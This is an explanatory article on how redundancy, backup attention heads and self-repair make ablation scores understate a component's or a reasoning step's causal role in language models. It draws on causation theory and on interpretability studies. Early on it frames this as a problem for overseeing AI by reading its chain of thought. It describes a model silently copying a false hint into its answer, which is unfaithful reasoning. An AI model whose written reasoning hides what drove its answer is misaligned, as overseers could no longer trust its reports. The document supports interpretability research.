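# How redundancy distorts ablation-based attribution of model reasoning

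## Measuring a part's contribution by removing it

Ablation-based attribution methods try to find which parts of a language model's reasoning produce its answer. The parts may be sentences the model wrote before answering, or pieces of the network that computed those sentences. A researcher removes one part, or replaces it with neutral or unrelated content, then runs the model again and compares the two outputs. The part's score depends on how much the answer changes, and is near zero if nothing changes.

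Ablation scores understate a part's contribution when a model contains redundancy, meaning that more than one part can do the same job. Removing any one of these parts changes little because another can still do the job, so all of them can score near zero. This matters for a proposal to oversee AI systems by reading their written reasoning for signs of trouble. As Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane point out in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), that works only if the written reasoning is tied to the computation behind the answer, and ablation is one of the main ways to check this.

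### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate steps, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. Such models "consume their own output tokens" (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025, *Thought Anchors*), so the 13, once written, is part of the input for every later token. The original question stays in the input too, so the model could in principle reach 30 without using the 13 it wrote.

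To compute each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers at every position in the text. This list is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original token's encoding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and usually a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. Each reads the running sum and adds its own output to it. After $L$ layers the state is

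$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's encoding, $a_k$ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of its MLP. The network then converts $h_L$ into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the state is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's term and run the rest of the network. But the later layers read the altered sum, so their outputs can change too, sometimes making up for part of the loss.

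### The ablation effect

For a part $i$ and some numerical measure $m$ of the output, the ablation effect is

$$E_i = m(\text{part } i \text{ present}) - m(\text{part } i \text{ removed}).$$

A positive effect means the part supported the output, and a negative effect means the part worked against it. For internal components, researchers often call the change in the measure an indirect effect, as Mueller (2024) explains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

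Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the three usual measures: the probability of the correct answer, the logit difference (the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer), and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares whole distributions. For an original distribution $P$ and an altered one $Q$, it is $\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$. Since the original distribution has zero divergence from itself, researchers simply report the divergence after the ablation. It is never negative, so it measures how far the output moved but not whether the answer got better or worse.

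The choice of measure affects how much a part appears to contribute. In a simplified example, a model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue only with "Paris" or "Rome", and one attention head adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of "Paris". The table shows the effect of removing that head at three different starting points.

| Logit difference, before → after | Probability of "Paris", before → after | Effect in logits | Effect in probability | KL divergence | Top answer changes? |
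|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 | 0.9997 → 0.9975 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.001 | No |
| 3 → 1 | 0.953 → 0.731 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | No |
| 1 → −1 | 0.731 → 0.269 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Yes |

The head does the same thing in every row, but its effect on the probability of "Paris" ranges from almost nothing to 46 percentage points, depending on how much other support "Paris" has. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally trust the logit difference most because it adds up in roughly the way the residual stream does. The difference can also move because the wrong answer's logit changed, so they advise checking the two logits separately. They are warier of yes-or-no measures for exploratory work. In the first two rows, a researcher who recorded only the top answer would conclude that the head did nothing.

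Work on written steps often relies on that kind of measure. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a step as critical if deleting it flips the answer. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure. They subtract the original answer's probability after the change from its probability before, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

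### Ways of removing a part

The simplest method is to delete one written step and keep all the others, which researchers call leave-one-out or single ablation. Truncation cuts off everything after a chosen step and makes the model answer immediately. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) used truncation and also corrupted the text by inserting a mistake into one sentence, paraphrasing the opening of the chain, or replacing the whole chain with dots.

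Researchers must also choose whether to keep the text after the altered step or have the model rewrite it. Suppose a researcher deletes the line that gives the hypotenuse as 13 but keeps "5 + 12 + 13 = 30". The model can then copy the answer from that later line. If the model rewrites the rest, it may work out 13 again. Lanham and colleagues regenerated the text that followed an inserted mistake. Bogdan and colleagues based their score on regeneration. For each sentence, they had the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, then computed the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers. In their preferred version, they count only runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of different meaning. They also tried leaving the text unchanged and blocking all later attention to one sentence, which intervenes on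 the network but still targets a written step.

Removing an internal component means replacing its output with another value, since a head cannot output nothing. Zero ablation sets the output to zeros, mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, and resample ablation copies in the value from a run on another input. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation in particular can push the network into states outside its normal range, where a broken output may be due more to the unusual state than to the loss of the part. Mean ablation can also produce unnatural values. Mueller cites the case of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a point they never occupy.

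Activation patching is a more controlled form of resampling. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, saves an activation from the first run and writes it into the second. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates those that handle the language. The method gives no score to a component that does the same work for both prompts, however much the answer depends on it.

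Patching can run in two directions, which can identify different parts. Noising starts from a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, and copies in an activation from a corrupted run to see whether the answer breaks. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and copies in a clean activation to see whether the right answer returns. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both input words, because damage to any of them breaks the completion. Denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of everything before it, while restoring the head does not help if "Peace" is still corrupted. When either of two parts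 is enough on its own to produce the answer, the pattern reverses and only denoising finds both.

Two experiments indicate how much these choices affect the results. Zhang and Nanda corrupted factual prompts for GPT-2 XL in two ways, by adding random noise to the subject's encoding and by swapping in a different subject. The peak effect of restoring MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared editing text with patching activations. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of look-ups among invented names, and replaced one intermediate name with another that led to a final answer they could predict. Editing the name in the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching the activations at the same words produced it in 76.9%. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its written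 steps. That may be right, but part of the gap could arise because patching is less effective at changing the answer. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which they treat as the upper limit for their method, worked in only 83% of cases.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

A researcher's attribution is faithful if its scores match what caused the output, while a model's chain of thought is faithful if the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Either can be faithful without the other.

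Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt for the triangle problem includes a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. An attribution that gives the hint a high score is then faithful to what the model did, and it reveals that the chain is not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws the same contrast between faithful reasoning, where information passes from the prompt through the chain to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning, where it can also bypass the chain. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so only an intervention on the chain can show whether the answer depends on it.

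Now suppose that the model's chain derives the hypotenuse twice. One line calculates the square root of 169, and another observes that 5, 12 and 13 are a well-known set of sides for a right triangle. The researcher deletes the first line, lets the model write the final sum again, and gets 30. Deleting only the second line also gives 30. Both lines score zero, even though the model may have taken the 13 from one of them every time. If it did, the scores are wrong, and so is any conclusion drawn from them that the chain played no part in the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) allows for this by capping the expected necessity of each step at $1/k$ when a model has $k$ redundant routes to its answer. A low score can therefore come from a model that ignores its reasoning or from one that reasons in several ways at once.

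The opposite error is also possible. An inserted mistake may change the answer because the model is reacting to text that no longer makes sense. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning produced before the conclusion was settled is not necessarily faithful, and that reasoning written afterward may still be an accurate account of the conclusion.

### Used, needed, or enough

Much of the confusion comes from using one score to answer three different questions: whether the model used a part in this run, whether it needed the part, and whether the part alone would have been enough.

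Use is the hardest of these to establish, because a component can contain relevant information that the model doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the claim that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations and the claim that changing it would change the output. Evidence for the first does not support the second. Replacing a part's content and predicting the result gives better evidence. If changing 13 to 14 in the triangle chain makes the model write 31, the model is using that line. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) treats this as complementary to deletion, because removing steps tests whether the model needs its chain, while injecting errors tests whether the chain constrains what follows. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have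 noticed that 14 conflicts with another line and corrected it.

Single ablation and noising test necessity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a set of components as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Whether a set is necessary always depends on what else remains in place. Zhai and colleagues make a related distinction for written steps. Whether a step was "generated in vain" and whether the model still needs it to reach the correct answer are questions that can have different answers, and their measure addresses only the second.

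A sufficiency test reverses the procedure by keeping the part, removing the rest, and checking whether the behaviour still occurs. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) give the model the problem and a chosen subset of its steps, sample five answers, and measure the fraction that are correct. They discard problems that the model can usually solve with no steps, since any subset would pass. They also require that the model be fairly likely to write the subset, because otherwise the single sentence "The answer is 30" would count as sufficient reasoning. Denoising is a weaker test of sufficiency, since the corrupted run still supplies everything that the two prompts have in common.

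For the triangle chain with two derivations, these tests give different results. Neither line is needed while the other is present, but either would probably be enough if the other were gone. Deleting the lines one at a time cannot show which of them the model read when it first wrote 30.

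## Why removing a redundant cause shows no effect

Deleting a line from the triangle chain to see whether the model still writes 30 applies a philosophical test of causation. David Hume proposed in 1748 that when one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lawyers call this the but-for test. People have to guess what would have happened if a historical event had not occurred, but a researcher can run a language model without the line and measure the difference, which is the ablation effect.

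Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. So if the answer changes when a researcher removes a part, that is evidence that the part was a cause, but an unchanged answer doesn't rule the part out as a cause.

### Two rocks and one bottle

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks land together, each hard enough to break the glass, the case is one of overdetermination. Had either of them not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by the but-for test neither throw was a cause. Ablating one component at a time misses both causes for the same reason.

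Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle used to be. This is called preemption. Removing either throw alone still leaves a broken bottle, so both throws score zero again, which is wrong for Suzy because her throw broke it. Billy's zero correctly reflects that his throw did nothing, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what would have happened to the bottle without Suzy's throw.

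Mueller's account of preemption in neural networks is slightly different: ablation finds the acting cause and misses only the backup. This is true if the backup does the job less well than the acting cause. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution, leaving about 0.3 detectable. A perfect backup would hide the acting cause too, as would a measure that records only the top answer.

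Lewis tried several repairs, the first of which was to link dependences into chains. Two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would have fired instead. But once the first assassin's bullet is in the air, the death depends on it, because the second has already given up. The bullet depends on the first assassin's aim, so a chain connects the aim to the death. The equivalent for a model is to intervene late, when the backup can no longer take over. Chains don't help with the bottle, because Billy's rock is still on its way when Suzy's hits. They can also produce false causes. In an example that Mueller borrows, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, which depends on the boulder, so the chain wrongly makes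 the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival.

In 2000 Lewis proposed asking what happens when an event changes slightly instead of disappearing. If Suzy throws a lighter rock, the bottle breaks differently, while a small change to Billy's throw makes no difference. He also imagined a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the higher rank. Changing the major's order changes what the soldiers do, and changing the sergeant's does not. The same reasoning favours changing a 13 to 14 in a line of the model's reasoning over deleting the line. If changing one of two such lines alters the answer and changing the other does not, the model is probably using the line whose change altered the answer. But the test depends on how large a change the researcher allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Billy's throw would have mattered too if he had thrown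 early enough.

### A rule, a derivation and a check

The triangle chain can be reduced to three parts. R is the rule that the perimeter is the sum of the three sides. M is the step that derives 13 from the Pythagorean theorem, and K is the check that recognises the well-known set of sides. Assume that the model cannot do the work of a missing line in its head. Writing 1 for a part that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the answer is right (1) or wrong (0) according to

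$$Y = R \times \max(M, K).$$

| Parts removed | Answer | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| M | 1 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0 |
| M and K | 0 | 1 |
| R and M | 0 | 1 |
| R and K | 0 | 1 |
| R, M and K | 0 | 1 |

Removing one part at a time gives R a score of 1 and again gives both M and K a score of 0. These scores add up to 1, which is exactly the effect of removing all three parts, so checking their sum against that effect would not expose the mistake, but removing M and K together does.

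Even the full table cannot show whether the model used both lines or used M and ignored K.

Removing parts cumulatively gives a different wrong result. Suppose the researcher deletes M, sees no change, and leaves it out. K is now essential, so the procedure ends with R and K. If the researcher deletes K first, it ends with R and M. Either pair is enough to produce the answer, but each omits a part that could also have produced it with R. Which part is omitted depends on the order of deletion.

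### AND, OR and additive combinations

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several components can feed a later one. In an AND combination the later component needs all of them. In an OR combination any one is enough. In an additive combination, which they call an ADDER gate, each supplies a share. With two inputs and a total effect of 1, the three look like this under removal:

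| Combination | Output with both | Output with one | Output with neither | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The useful quantity is the difference between the last two columns. If $E_{ij}$ is the effect of removing parts $i$ and $j$ together, then

$$I_{ij} = E_{ij} - E_i - E_j.$$

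$I_{ij}$ is −1 for AND, 0 for the additive case and +1 for OR. Since $E_{ij} - E_i$ is the effect of removing $j$ after removing $i$, a positive $I_{ij}$ means that $j$ matters more when $i$ is absent than when it is present, as expected if each can substitute for the other. For M and K, $I_{ij}$ is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

For R and M, $I_{RM}$ is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, which makes them look independent, but the derivation M is no use without the rule R. Once K is gone, removing either R or M breaks the answer, so both single effects are 1, the joint effect is still 1, and $I_{RM}$ becomes 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The redundancy between M and K had also hidden M's dependence on R.

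Testing pairs can also miss redundant causes. If the chain contained a third derivation of 13, removing any two would leave the answer unchanged, and only removing all three would show an effect.

Chen and colleagues looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, an early and fairly simple language model. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They searched for important connections between components by noising (damaging a working run) and by denoising (repairing a damaged one). They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and additive if they found it both ways. Then, for each receiving component, they removed one or two connections of the same type, repeated this 30 times, and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as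 removing one, while removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect.

The OR result is partly circular, because the researchers labeled a connection OR when damaging it alone showed no effect. The OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from parts with the same function, while AND connections usually came from parts with different functions. This pattern is more informative, because the functions came from an earlier analysis of the task and not from the labeling. How common each type is remains unclear, since the proportions changed with the search method.

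### A case where the output saturates

Networks work with continuous numbers, so a redundant part rarely has an effect of exactly zero. Mueller describes two neurons that both raise the activation of a third, B, which levels off near its maximum. To put numbers on this, suppose that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are 1 when the two neurons are active and 0 otherwise, and that

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6a_1 + 6a_2 - 3)}}.$$

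| Active neurons | Total input to the curve | B | Loss in B compared with both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 0.9999 | – |
| Either one | 3 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Neither | −3 | 0.047 | 0.952 |

Removing either neuron alone has an effect of about 0.047. Removing both has an effect of 0.952, about ten times the sum of their individual effects. A researcher who kept only parts with an individual effect above 0.1 would discard both neurons, even though B is close to zero without them.

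If B is the probability of the answer, the researcher can avoid the curve by measuring logits instead. The total input is then the logit difference, each neuron accounts for 6 of the 12 points lost when both are gone, and the excess disappears. The two neurons were additive, and only the probability scale made them look redundant. But if B is a neuron inside the network, later layers receive only the flattened value, and changing the output measure can't undo that. A positive $I_{ij}$ computed from probabilities could therefore reflect either the model or the measure, so the calculation is worth repeating in logits before calling two components redundant.

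### Mueller's case that ablation studies miss causes

Mueller's 2024 paper uses these examples to criticize interpretability research in general, because most of the field's causal methods share the weaknesses of the but-for test. These weaknesses matter little in everyday life, where two rocks seldom hit a bottle at the same instant. But a network layer contains many neurons acting at once, and some are likely to have similar effects. Mueller concludes that ablation methods probably have much lower recall (the share of true causes they find) than researchers assume, though nobody knows how many components they miss or what kind.

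The evidence for widespread redundancy is mostly indirect. Mueller cites studies that found redundancy in pre-trained networks, including in how they handle grammatical agreement. He also notes that researchers can prune models, or distil them into smaller ones, with little loss of performance. Pruning alone can't establish redundancy, because the removed parts could have been either duplicates or idle.

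Mueller argues that the components ablation misses may not be random. If models encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, ablation will keep missing those kinds, and the resulting picture of the model will be biased as well as incomplete. This is his reply to one of two objections he expects, that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. His reply is a conjecture, since he does not show which phenomena would be affected, but it means that finding most of the causes doesn't guarantee a representative sample.

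The other objection is that the puzzles concern all-or-nothing events, while effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller answers that when several components all push a later one towards the same value, they are still hard to find by testing one at a time, as in the saturating example. Researchers also tend to keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, which makes a continuous measurement binary.

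He cautions that, at the time of writing, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known cases involved preemption, such as backup heads, which take over when other attention heads fail. When several components in a network support the same result, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them produces a measurable change. Chen and colleagues found that additive connections contributed much more to the output than AND or OR connections.

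Their OR connections come closer to the missing example. Cutting a connection changes only the receiving component's input, so the other components feeding it cannot have compensated, as a backup head would. This suggests that both inputs were already active and that each was largely sufficient on its own. But Chen and colleagues kept about the same number of connections from noising and denoising, so a connection that noising "missed" may have ranked below the cut-off. The evidence also comes from GPT-2 small, which is far from a large model.

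In cases of preemption, a researcher can remove the components already found and see what becomes important, but in cases of overdetermination, removing single components may not reveal any to start from. Mueller suggests using more varied inputs, because two components may overlap only on a narrow set. For example, a neuron that responds to geography and another that responds to politics could look interchangeable on questions about countries but behave differently on other topics.

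### Testing a cause under changed circumstances

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define causation in a way that gives sensible answers about the bottle. One line of work keeps the but-for test but applies it under altered circumstances. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation by a set of variables and equations that fix each variable's value from the others, much as the formula for Y does above. Slightly simplified, their definition counts $X = x$ as an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

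1. Both $X = x$ and the outcome actually occurred.
2. There is some setting of other variables, possibly different from their real values, under which changing $X$ changes the outcome. With $X$ left at $x$, the outcome must survive that setting or any part of it, even if any of the remaining variables go back to their real values.
3. No smaller part of $X$ would meet the first two conditions.

R counts as a cause because removing it alone makes the answer wrong. To test M, we set K to 0. Removing M then makes the answer wrong, and restoring it makes the answer right, so M also counts as a cause. K does too, by the same test with M set to 0. All three parts therefore count as causes, whereas single ablation found only R.

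The second half of condition 2 excludes events that didn't contribute to the outcome. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw, which would seem to make his throw a cause even when Suzy's rock arrived first. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, which in reality it did not. If Suzy doesn't throw and this variable is set to its actual value, the bottle stays intact even though Billy threw, so his throw fails condition 2.

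This works only if the description includes a variable that depends on which cause acted. The three-variable chain has none, so K counts as a cause even if the model copied 13 from M and never used K. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also need to measure something else, such as which line supplied the 13 in the final sum.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter definition. When testing a cause, we may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. K was present, so we can't set it to 0, and M alone is not a cause. M and K together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". This corresponds closely to what joint ablation measures. It also separates OR from AND, because in the AND case each part is a cause by itself. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because if Billy's rock is held to its actual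 miss, removing her throw saves the bottle. The equivalent in a network is to remove one component while holding later ones at their values from the original run, so that no backup can respond. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove one definition right, and argues only that a definition can be useful.

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives a case where these definitions disagree. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, Jane's dose is not part of a cause of Bob's death, because removing Julie's is enough to save him. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a lethal dose, Jane's dose would be part of the cause, even though the actual events are the same. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, Jane's dose is part of the cause in both situations.

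Joint ablation would miss Jane as well. Removing her dose has an effect of 0, removing Julie's has an effect of 1, and removing both has an effect of 1, so the joint effect is no larger than the sum of the separate effects. Jane's contribution shows up only if someone halves Julie's dose instead of removing it. A component that supplies half of what the output needs would be hidden in the same way by one that supplies all of it. Whether researchers detect the weaker component can depend on whether they replace the stronger one's output with zero, an average or something in between.

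### Degree of responsibility

Calling R, M and K all causes loses a real difference, since the answer depends on R in a way that it does not depend on M. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, restore it by counting how far circumstances would have to change before a cause became decisive. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change, the degree of responsibility is

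$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

and anything that is not a cause gets 0. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has responsibility 1, because one switched vote reverses the result. In an 11–0 win, five others must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter's share is 1/6.

R is decisive with no other change, so it scores 1. M and K each become decisive once the other is removed, so $k = 1$ and each scores 1/2. These scores add up to 2, so unlike Shapley values, they do not divide the credit for a single correct answer. They are closer to a measure of fragility, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check how well a system tolerates faults. For example, if each of three states has responsibility 1/3, the system can lose any two and still work.

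The score, like the definition it builds on, depends on how the situation is described. If Suzy's rock arrives first and the description records whose rock hit the bottle, her responsibility is 1, because holding Billy's rock to its actual miss requires no change. Chockler and Halpern note that one might object to this scenario, in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, who is perfectly accurate, still misses the standing bottle. Ruling it out lowers her responsibility to 1/2. The same worry arises when we disable a component and hold its backup at its old value, because the network might never enter that state by itself.

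### The cost with many parts

For three parts, all eight combinations fit in a small table. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ combinations, so a chain of 20 steps has more than a million. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so removing them one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt, removing every pair takes 10,296, and removing every group of three takes 487,344.

A part's degree of responsibility indicates which stage of ablation will find it. If removal is the only change allowed and removing more parts never repairs the answer, ablating single parts finds exactly those with responsibility 1. Ablating all pairs as well finds those with 1/2, and adding all triples finds those with 1/3. In the 11–0 election, a researcher who could only switch votes would see no change in the result until they switched six at once.

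Cleverer search can help in particular cases, but no known shortcut always works. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) report in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that checking for a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition is NP-complete even when every variable has only two values, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They place the updated definition in a class believed to be harder. Halpern's 2015 version is easier to check than either, but can still take a lot of computation. These results assume that someone has written down the equations. Nobody has done this for a chain of thought, so researchers have to test each combination by running the model, often many times because its answers vary.

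Limiting which parts enter the test reduces the work. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies Halpern's 2015 definition to one explicit pool of suspected causes and another of variables to hold fixed. In the R-M-K chain, leaving K out of the suspected causes would give M a score of zero again, because the test could never remove M and K together.

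## Components that compensate after an ablation

The table for the triangle chain was based on the assumption that deleting M leaves K unchanged. In a network, removing one component often changes what the others do. Suppose an attention head in layer 9 adds support for the answer "Mary", and a researcher replaces its output with an average. Layers 10 and 11 then read a residual stream that contains less support for "Mary". Their outputs shift, and if the shift favours "Mary", it restores some of the lost support before the network computes its logits. Researchers call this offsetting shift self-repair, even if the later components have no repair function.

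### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it writes towards the output itself, while every other component keeps its original value. Its total effect is the change in the output once later components have responded, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. If $D$ is the direct effect and $T$ the total effect, the compensation is

$$C = D - T,$$

and the share restored is $C/D$. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up 0.3, or 60% of the direct effect.

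Researchers can estimate a component's direct effect without ablating anything. The residual stream is a sum, so they can take the component's own term and apply the weights that convert the stream into logits. Path patching instead changes one head's output while freezing the other attention heads so they can't respond.

The total effect can be much smaller than the direct effect in two simple ways. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes extreme versions, in which the total effect is zero. The made-up numbers below show partial versions. Each entry is a contribution to the correct answer's logit.

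| Case | Early head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor, network intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Suppressor, early head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, network intact | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Backup, early head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In both cases the direct effect is 2.0, the total effect is 0.6, and the later component restores 70%. But the suppressor was already cancelling most of the early head's output before the ablation, whereas the backup did nothing until the early head was ablated. A researcher who knew only the direct and total effects could not tell the two cases apart.

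### Early findings, 2022 to 2024

The first detailed case came from GPT-2 small, on the task that Chen and colleagues also used, in which the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer attention away from it. Three "name movers" then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, while two "negative name movers" lower its logit. On average, the intact model gave the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the repeated name.

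To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, other heads had become the main contributors. They kept the eight with the largest effects, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. The negative name movers also worked less strongly against "Mary", and one now supported it. So this first case probably included both patterns in the table.

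The 5% is a share of the model's whole logit difference. The name movers were not the only contributors to that difference, so the 5% does not mean that the other heads restored 95% of what the name movers had written.

The backup heads were also easy to overlook in tests of the whole circuit. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from this circuit and from the full model, the full model did much better than the circuit, which exposed the circuit's gaps. They also searched again after an ablation, which resembles what later work calls conditional co-ablation.

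Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with its output from another prompt. They used 15 replacement prompts per ablation and measured the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit.

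McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation could also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In some examples, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

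At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how regular the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. Almost all of the response at that layer came from the MLPs, so compensation there was mainly a loss of suppression. The results also varied considerably with the replacement prompt, and the ablated layer's own contribution was roughly zero only when averaged over several replacements.

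Both studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, using a million tokens for the smaller models. Many heads in later layers had a smaller total effect than direct effect, but the amount of repair varied so much that Rushing and Nanda declined to give a single percentage. For the same head, repair ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the original direct effect on others, so that removing the head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that showed no clear correlation with the losses from ablating it.

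### Normalisation and suppressor neurons

Part of this repair involves no later head or neuron at all. Just before computing its logits, a network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size, an operation called LayerNorm (some models use a close relative). Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains is amplified. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

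$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a correct token with a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it. If the ablation shrinks the divisor by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though every other component has written exactly what it wrote before.

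The type of ablation affects how often this happens. On the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe this as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They capped each token's share between 0 and 100% so that extreme values wouldn't dominate the average, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication.

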